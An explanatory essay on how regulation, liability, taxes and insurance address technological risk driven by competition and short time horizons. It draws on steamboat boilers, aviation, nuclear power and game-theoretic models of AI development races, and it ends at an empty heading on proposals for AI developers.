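# Regulation as a remedy for technological risk driven by competition and short-term incentives

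## Regulation and risks that come from institutions: the background

Regulation is one of the main ways governments try to make dangerous technology safer. The first federal safety law in the United States, passed in 1838, dealt with exploding steamboat boilers. Later laws there and elsewhere covered aircraft, nuclear power stations and medicines, and legislators are now writing rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The danger in all these fields comes partly from the technology, as when a metal fatigues or a drug has an unpredicted effect, and partly from the organisations that build and run it, which may race each other, skimp on safety or plan only a few years ahead. Economists, lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much binding rules can do to reduce the danger that comes from these organisations.

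### Hazards in the artefact and hazards in the institution

The steamboat boiler is a convenient example because it had both problems. The strength of its iron plate was uncertain, and nobody properly understood why boilers burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe a common belief that the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s, partly by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Ignorance of this sort is a hazard in the artefact. Even the most careful owner faced it, and the way to reduce it was to run experiments.

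An owner might know from an inspector that his boiler plate is weak and sail anyway to beat a rival. According to *Steamboat Racing and Boiler Explosions*, a popular history, many early races began when two boats met and each tried to reach the next landing first and take the passengers and freight. Experiments would not remove this hazard, because it lies in the institution, meaning the firm, the people who run it and the market that rewards them. It is uncertain how often captains knowingly took this risk, and Langlois and colleagues call racing a "perhaps debatable" cause of explosions. But contemporaries did worry about owners who would knowingly run bad boilers. In 1869 the editors of Scientific American, in *Boiler Explosions*, called for compulsory inspection, severe penalties and a bar on running a boiler even one day after an inspector had condemned it, which would be useful only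 if some owners would otherwise keep running condemned boilers.

Law can do little about ignorance of a risk beyond paying for research. It can do more when an owner knows about the risk but lacks a reason to act, because inspections, fines and the threat of losing a licence give him one. A law can also bind his competitors at the same time, whereas an owner who holds back only out of conscience loses business to them.

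Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call risk of this kind structural, meaning that changing any one participant's behaviour leaves the level of danger roughly the same. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A better brake, with fewer false alarms, might have removed the temptation to switch it off, so technical and institutional causes are not sharply separate. Still, an inquiry confined to the vision software would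 have missed why the car failed to brake.

Organisations without commercial rivals can face such pressure too, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the agency's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that came off the fuel tank, and listed schedule pressure and years of tight budgets among the causes. The board also warned against ending an inquiry in the usual way, by fixing the part that broke, replacing the person closest to the failure and assuming the problem is solved. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission had asked NASA for an independent safety office. NASA set one up, but its safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they oversaw, and reviewers criticised the same lack of independence in 1990,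 1999 and 2002.

A risk can be structural and still be someone's fault. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in the discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But the owner who sails with a condemned boiler is to blame for what happens, even though his incentives explain why replacing him may change little.

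### Externality, race and time horizon

An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The socially best level of care minimises the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. A firm that bears none of the harm minimises only *x*, so it spends nothing on care.

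Most firms bear some of the harm, and the same logic applies to them in weaker form. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It is well worth taking, because it reduces expected harm by $4 million. But an owner who would bear only a tenth of the harm would save just $400,000, less than the precaution costs, and so would decline to take it.

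Even a monopolist would decline the precaution. In a race, where being first is worth much more than being second, firms have a further reason to decline it, because time spent on safety lowers their chance of winning. A firm that takes the precaution then loses part of the expected value of the prize as well as the money it spends. Formal models of races show how the size of that loss depends on what rivals do.

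A decision-maker's time horizon is how far ahead they consider consequences. A manager who expects to leave in three years has little personal reason to spend money now to guard against an accident ten years away, even if the firm would have to pay for the damage. The cost would fall on the manager's successors, so a short time horizon acts much like an externality.

Markets do sometimes provide safety. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Its sales never recovered after its early crashes, and other manufacturers paid close attention and built much safer jets. The harm was immediate and visible, and it fell on the customers. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to gases called CFCs. This solved the problem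 for users, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. That damage took decades to understand, and no refrigerator buyer had a private reason to prevent it. Governments dealt with it through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen concludes that markets supply safety poorly where harm is slow, diffuse, hard to measure or borne by others. He calls safety "non-market" when firms have no short-term commercial interest in providing it.

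### The instruments

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines regulation very broadly in its glossary, as all the instruments by which governments set requirements on enterprises and citizens. For dangerous technology, it is more useful to define regulation somewhat more narrowly, as binding public rules on an activity, backed by inspection and penalties. This definition excludes voluntary pledges but includes liability law and taxes, although economists often use "regulation" only for standards and licences, as distinct from liability law and taxes. The two early steamboat laws, of 1838 and 1852, contain examples of most of the main instruments, as Langlois and colleagues describe them.

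- A standard sets a level of safety that everyone must reach. Under the 1852 law inspectors tested boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure. Where a standard fixes only the outcome and leaves the method to the firm, the OECD calls it performance-based.
- A licence makes official permission a condition of acting at all, so that an authority can check beforehand and withdraw the permission later. The 1852 inspectors could license engineers and pilots.
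- Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Under strict liability they always pay; under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. The 1838 law made the mere fact of an explosion presumptive evidence of negligence.
- A corrective tax charges a firm for the harm that its activity can be expected to do, whether or not an accident happens.
- A disclosure duty obliges a firm to reveal what it knows to customers, inspectors or the public. After 1852 boilermakers had to use iron plate that carried a stamp of its quality.
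- A ban forbids the activity or the product. After an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, a bill in the House of Representatives called for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers. The bill died soon after a committee reported it to the House.

The instruments differ in what the state must know to use them. To set a good standard, officials must know roughly how much care is worth taking. Under strict liability, a court need only observe the harm, and the firm, which usually knows its own business better, works out the right level of care itself. Under a negligence rule, the court must know the right level of care. Negligence also has a gap, Shavell points out, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing however much of the risky activity it engages in, and courts find it hard to include matters such as research and development in the standard of care.

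Liability also has weaknesses. In Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. Liability costs nothing to run until harm occurs, but once victims sue, by some estimates it consumes a dollar or more in costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. Inability to pay matters most for catastrophic technologies. A firm that could cause more harm than it owns is "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages gives it too little reason to take care. Taxes avoid that problem, but they require the state to estimate the expected harm, which Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, treats as their main handicap. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*,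 found that combining liability and safety rules generally works better than using either alone, because safety rules suffer from the regulator's ignorance, liability suffers from the firm's chance of escaping payment, and each makes up for some of the other's weakness.

### Irreversible harm and people not yet born

People who give great weight to the long-term future have particular reasons to care about the regulation of technological risk. The market responded to the Comet after aircraft crashed. Survivors and onlookers drew the lesson, and airlines bought other planes. Markets can respond this way when a society can absorb the first failure. After an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of humanity, or a loss of control over very powerful AI, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson, so the precautions have to come before the accident.

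Future people also cannot discipline a careless firm in any of the usual ways, because they cannot vote, buy anything, or sue a company that dissolved before they were born. In Shavell's model their losses count toward the harm, *h*, like anyone else's, but no market or court charges the firm for them, and only people alive now can impose such a charge.

Future people would not necessarily want the strictest possible rules. They inherit medicines and energy sources as well as dangers, so they also lose something when a rule stops a useful technology. Nielsen cites treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as cases where governments acted on anticipated harm, and argues that humanity responds better the worse a threat looks in advance. But this requires broad agreement about the threat, and he sees enormous barriers to such agreement about AI systems far more capable than people.

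### Four objections and the comparison that tests them

The argument for regulation so far assumes that the legislature is well informed and wants to serve the public. Critics doubt this on four grounds.

Rules may come too late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons, including the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

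Regulation may also serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is predictable when a few companies have a great deal at stake and each member of the public has little. The case of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people, offers some support for this objection. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed the regulator as well as faulty design and financial pressure to compete with Airbus. Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf had failed to pass on safety concerns, and officials described cases in which their managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request.

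A rule may work as written and still raise total risk or destroy more benefit than it saves. Carvão and colleagues mention rules that entrench incumbents, and rules that firms design around so that the risk remains but is harder to see. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that shuttle managers deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" at the expense of the fundamentals of safety.

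The last objection is that governments have elections to win and rivals of their own. Carvão and colleagues observe that American politicians often describe AI as a winner-takes-all race for economic and geopolitical supremacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. This is the steamboat owner's reasoning applied to states. The objection is arguably more serious than the others, because the remedy for a race is a rule that binds every competitor, and no authority can impose one on governments as a government can on firms.

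How much these objections count against regulation depends on what one compares it with. The economist Harold Demsetz, in a 1969 essay quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and declares the existing one inefficient because the two differ. He preferred to compare real arrangements with each other. He was criticising economists who treated a flaw in a market as a case for government action, but the warning applies just as well to a critic who finds a flaw in a regulator and concludes that firms would do better alone. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, notes that Demsetz had himself made this mistake two years earlier, in his study of property rights.

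Imperfect regulation should therefore be compared with its realistic alternative, which is usually some mixture of lawsuits, customers' reactions, voluntary pledges and competition, and seldom a careful industry. Leaving that mixture in place is also a decision. *What Is Government Failure*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses the possibility that a government can fail by inaction as well as by action.

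The comparison must also allow for what would have happened anyway. Steamboat travel was growing safer before Congress passed any boiler law, so a fall in explosions after a statute is weak evidence that the statute worked, unless one first subtracts the existing trend. A disaster under regulation is also weak evidence that regulation failed, because regulation may have prevented others. Measuring the effect of aircraft certification would require knowing how many aircraft with flaws as serious as the 737 MAX's would have flown without it, which nobody can observe directly. The closest substitutes are formal models and the history of industries before and after their rules changed.

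## How competition lowers spending on safety

Most formal models of races start from the trade-off between safety and the chance of winning. An example with invented numbers shows how this trade-off can lead two firms to take risks that both would prefer to avoid.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms race to build a technology. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, unless its product causes a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each firm 100. Each firm can be careful or fast. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time, and a fast winner 20%. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

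- If both are careful, each firm wins a safe prize with probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, which is worth 49. The 2% chance of losing 100 takes away 2, so each expects 47.
- If both are fast, each wins a safe prize with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, worth 40. The 20% chance of disaster takes away 20, so each expects 20.
- If one is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. The fast firm expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 16.4 = 47.6. The careful firm expects 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 − 16.4 = 3.2.

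| What a firm expects | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47 | 3.2 |
| Firm is fast | 47.6 | 20 |

A firm expects more from being fast whether its rival is careful (47.6 rather than 47) or fast (20 rather than 3.2). So both firms are fast, and each expects 20, though each would expect 47 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The pressure to be fast is mostly defensive, because a firm gains only 0.6 by racing past a careful rival but gives up 16.8 by staying careful against a fast one. These figures leave out externalities, so the true loss from racing is larger if a disaster also hurts bystanders.

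A costlier disaster makes the firms more careful, but it may not stop them from racing. Below a cost of about 104 per firm, they are in a dilemma zone, where each is driven to be careless although both would be better off if both were careful. If a disaster costs each firm 110, a firm with a careful rival expects 46.8 from care and about 46 from speed, so it stays careful. But a firm with a fast rival expects 18 from speed and only 1.6 from care, so it races. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both firms are careful and one in which both race, and which occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm would stay careful against a fast rival only if a disaster cost it more than about 567.

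The threshold is so high because a firm's own care does little to reduce the risk when its rival is fast. Switching to speed raises the chance of disaster by 14.4 percentage points against a careful rival, but by only 3.6 points against a fast one, because most of the danger already exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. In the two-firm example, the loss cancels only partly, since a firm's own choice still affects the risk.

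Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies the case with two stable outcomes, where a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. It quotes the heads of two AI companies who seemed to be in that position in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In the paper's model, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms are slow to learn this, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops first is at a disadvantage while its rival continues unaware. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that two evenly matched firms pause voluntarily when their technology is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but race when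 it is far ahead.

### Rivals, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds the first AI. The project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

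The size of *μ* depends on the technology. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners, but when it is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking risks.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its project is now less safe by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s = μ/(en)*, which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *μ/(en)*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The risk therefore grows with the number of teams, *n*, and the enmity between them, *e*.

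Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

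Surprisingly, competition is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team then needs to move only fast enough to keep the second team from challenging it, so its safety depends on the gap between them. If the gap is narrow, the leader sacrifices a lot of safety for speed. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

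However, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own if enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

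The result about information rests on a strong assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), instead models a race in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Learning about rivals then makes teams compete harder if they are close and relax if they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when a small lead is nearly decisive. In noisier races, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, and real technological races probably are noisy, since luck and the choice of research direction matter as well as resources. The paper also lets the losing team's technology cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the laggards who cut the most corners, and because each team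 can leave some of the safety work to the other.

A little experimental evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a stylised race chose between safe and unsafe development mainly according to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position. They chose unsafe development mainly because they had fallen behind. A game is weak evidence about how a company with a board and lawyers would behave, but the result suggests that a firm's record of caution while it leads may be a poor guide to what it will do when it trails.

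### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a level that a team simply chooses. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must instead divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. They are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe, called doom in the model.

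Even if total resources stay the same, spreading them over more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that size, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race because letting a rival win would be worse. Take the prize and the loss from the two-firm example, and suppose that whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If the rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the same risk of disaster, for an expected value of −60. Both firms would prefer that nobody built the technology, but if one of them is going to build it, each would rather get there first. When UChicago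 Harris (2026), the public policy school where Wioletta Dziuda teaches, asked her why firms would still race, she replied, "Because other firms are racing." She and her co-authors think this may explain why some heads of AI companies invest billions in the technology while warning about it and asking for regulation.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom on arrival depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. When there are few firms, more resources can lower the risk, because each firm has enough to spend on safety as well as speed, but above the critical size they raise it.

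A limit on computing power, a common proposal for slowing an AI race, would therefore delay AGI in either kind of market but could make it more dangerous when it arrives in a concentrated one. A regulator would have to judge which side of the threshold the industry was on. That presumably depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about.

More rivals may not mean more danger. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two rivals are usually the most dangerous number when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. A looser technology is more powerful, and the loosest one sets the risk for everybody. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up power without making anyone safer, so in a stable outcome all players choose the same level of restriction, which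 depends only on the player who most wants to win. The gain from loosening slightly further is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more players.

A lone developer would also be safer than two in Polborn's model, so the disagreement is about the effect of a third rival and any after it. It seems to depend on whether a new entrant leads firms to shift a limited budget from safety to speed or only lowers everyone's chance of winning. Both may happen in practice, so the number of firms alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a race is.

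### When firms wait too long

Competition can also make firms too slow to launch, at least by their own standards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose products may be unsafe. Each firm can launch in the first of two periods, which reveals whether its product is safe, or spend that period on testing, which catches some flaws. A firm that launches early keeps more than half the market if its rival launches later. If a firm's product proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

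The results of their payoff formulas vary widely with the inputs. Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period across the market, an unsafe one costs 250 in liability, the early launcher keeps 60% of the market, and the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The two columns below differ in how good the tests are and how likely a flaw is.

| What each firm expects | Tests catch every flaw; 30% chance of a flaw | Tests catch 75% of flaws; 40% chance of a flaw |
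|---|---|---|
| Both launch early | 32.5 | 10 |
| Both wait and test | 35 | 8.1 |
| Launches early alone | 37 | −4 |
| Waits while the rival launches | 28 | 24 |

If safety tests are perfect, both firms would do better by waiting, but each gains by launching early whatever the other does, which leads to a race to the bottom. If tests are imperfect and a flaw is more likely, both firms would do better if both launched, since only a launch can show for certain whether the product is safe. But each would rather free-ride by learning from the other's launch, so neither launches.

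In the general model, as the chance of a flaw rises, firms first race to the bottom, then hold back too much, and eventually all wait to launch, as they should. In some cases a firm launches early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out. A race is more likely when the first mover has a larger advantage. It is also more likely when the products are more similar, because a firm is then more likely to face a safe rival in the second period and has more to gain from launching first. Many AI products are built on a few similar models, so this condition may well hold in the AI industry.

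In Choi and colleagues' model, firms wait too long by the standard of the two firms' combined profit, which leaves out most of the harm to other people. Where that harm is large, they find that society usually does best if neither firm launches early, so a delay that costs the firms money may be good for the public. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which rules out irreversible catastrophes. The result fits driverless cars, which Choi and colleagues mention as another application, better than the extreme risks in the other models.

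### Evidence from industries

Empirical evidence that competition erodes safety or honesty is harder to find than theoretical models of it, partly because firms hide misconduct. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), one of the largest studies, examined vehicle emissions tests in New York State. The state licenses private garages to carry out the tests and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Drivers of polluting cars want a pass, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a regular customer can cost a garage thousands of dollars in repair work.

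Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared the pass rates of garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points, a small effect given that 93% of cars passed. The researchers estimate that if no garage had had a nearby rival, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure, an increase of about 2% on the roughly two million that did.

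A link between crowded areas and high pass rates could have innocent causes, such as better mechanics in cities. Several checks make these less likely:

- Some 442 garages served only the fleets of bodies such as city governments and utilities, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby.
- A common trick is to erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test. The rules made this easier for cars built before the 2001 model year. Competition raised pass rates for those older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
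- Owners of luxury cars rarely switch garages, and competition did not raise their pass rates.
- Garages in their first year of testing, which had few regular customers and often failed, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues still warn that the results do not prove causation, because garages choose where to open. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. Their estimate that the false passes caused as much extra pollution as a million additional cars is much less certain, since it assumes that each falsely passed car emitted twenty times as much as an average one. The garages were themselves part of a system of regulation, so the study does not show that competition is bad for safety in general. Its main lesson is that inspectors who compete for customers tend to go easy on them.

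Bennett and colleagues describe similar findings in other fields. Liver-transplant centres that faced competition were more likely to put patients into intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. This was dishonest but legal, and it did little net harm to patients because the centres' exaggerations largely cancelled out. When a third agency entered the bond-rating market, ratings rose and became less accurate. Chinese manufacturers that faced stronger competition tended to avoid more tax.

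Other evidence suggests the opposite. Jie Chen and three colleagues found that companies facing more competitive threats committed less misconduct (*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). To test whether competition was the cause, they looked at industries where a large tariff cut had suddenly exposed firms to foreign competition, and misconduct fell there too. Companies under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Chen and colleagues think competition disciplines lazy managers. They also found that firms caught in misconduct lost ground in the market, but only if they had strong competitors.

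The two sets of findings may be compatible, much as the market punished the maker of the Comet but not the makers of CFC refrigerators. Competitors can benefit when a firm injures its workers or has a public scandal, whereas a false emissions certificate pleases the customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI companies. It expects fierce competition to make them spend considerably on preventing many ordinary accidents, because reliable products sell better, but argues that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. It cites a growing number of news reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are much weaker evidence than 28 million emissions tests, but there is no comparable record for catastrophes that have not yet happened.

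## Short time horizons and limited liability

A firm with no rival can still spend too little on safety. Suppose a monopolist's plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and $20 million a year of extra maintenance would cut the chance to 0.5%. The maintenance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the cost. But whether the firm buys it depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for and when it would have to pay.

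If the firm owns only $1 billion, a court can take no more than that. The maintenance then saves the firm 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, a quarter of what it costs. The firm would need more than $4 billion in assets for the maintenance to pay for itself.

A richer firm could pay in full, but might not have to until ten years after the accident, because injuries can take years to appear and lawsuits are slow. If it discounts the future at 15% a year, it treats $1.15 next year as worth $1 today, and it values the $50 million saving at 50/1.15¹⁰, or about $12 million. So it also declines the maintenance. It would pay for the maintenance if the delay were shorter than about six and a half years or its discount rate were below 9.6%.

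### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause takes too little care and engages in activities it should avoid. In one example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million.

Limited liability reduces care less under a negligence rule. Suppose the courts count the $20 million of maintenance as due care. A firm that skips it faces the whole 1% chance of losing its assets, while a firm that buys it faces no liability, so the maintenance is worth buying once a firm's assets exceed $2 billion. The firm with $1 billion in assets would still skip it.

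Owners can also arrange for a company to have few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a taxi alleged that its owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

There is good evidence that the problem matters in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites several studies of environmental damage, including one by the economist Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling in Texas. After the state required producers to carry a form of insurance, small producers did less environmental damage, and much of their output shifted to larger firms with better records.

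### Lawsuits compared with safety rules

Knowledge is one factor in Shavell's comparison of liability with safety rules, and in the case of the plant it favours liability. The owner knows what maintenance costs and what it achieves, whereas a regulator may order too much or too little of it. This advantage is smaller when a technology is so new that the firm does not understand the risk either.

Safety rules work better than liability when a firm could not pay for the harm it might cause. A firm with $1 billion cannot pay for an accident that does more damage than that, but it can afford $20 million of maintenance if an inspector insists on it. Shavell notes that such a rule may have to be backed by criminal punishment, since a fine also does little to deter a firm with few assets.

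The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. People who breathe in an odourless carcinogen may never know it, or may be unable to prove years later which firm released it. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If victims successfully sue only one firm in four, Shavell's formula sets damages at four times the harm, so that the expected payment equals the harm. This correction does not work for judgment-proof firms, because they cannot pay even for the harm itself.

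Lawsuits cost less than yearly inspections when accidents are rare, but they would probably cost more for pollution that continuously affects millions of people.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that the current arrangement, in which courts deal with everyday accidents and regulators directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment, is broadly sensible. The plant in the example is one of these serious hazards. A firm that obeyed a safety rule would still pay nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, which costs other people $50 million a year in expected harm, so it might run the plant even if the profits were smaller than that harm. A tax equal to the expected harm would prevent this. The firm would owe $100 million a year without the maintenance and $50 million with it, so it would buy the maintenance, and it would close the plant if the profits did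 not cover the tax. But to set the tax, the state would have to know the probability of an accident both with and without the maintenance.

Liability can also deter too much. Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider firms whose innovations benefit society more than they benefit the firm. Fear of lawsuits may keep such firms from useful work, so they argue that complying with a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the damages it pays. A judgment-proof firm would benefit from this protection only up to the value of its assets.

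### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

If the law made the plant's owner insure against the full $10 billion, a well-informed insurer would charge about $100 million a year without the maintenance and $50 million with it. The owner would then buy the maintenance. This works much like the tax, except that an insurer with its own money at stake estimates the risk. The owner has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

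Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they cannot. His 1986 paper gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than it would if it were uninsured and stood to lose $200 million in an accident. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make the insured less careful.

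Some possible losses are also larger than any insurer will cover. The main American example is nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of each plant site must buy the largest policy on the market, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay more. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

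The scheme compensated people well after the one serious American accident it has faced, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet exhausted a site's own policy.

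A much larger accident could exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics of the Act therefore call the cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims might receive compensation later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits. The industry still considers the cap necessary for building any new reactor.

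The Act seems to do less for deterrence. After a $10 billion accident, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay the same $100 million as the others, or 1% of the harm. It would also lose an expensive reactor, and sharing the bill gives every owner an interest in how the others run theirs. But most of the pressure to protect the public from a catastrophe has to come from the NRC's licences and inspections.

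Even the shared layer of insurance depends on the owners' ability to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the auditing arm of Congress, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, which shield their parent companies' assets. The subsidiary that owes the money may have little besides the reactor, even if its parent is rich.

### Proposals for AI developers

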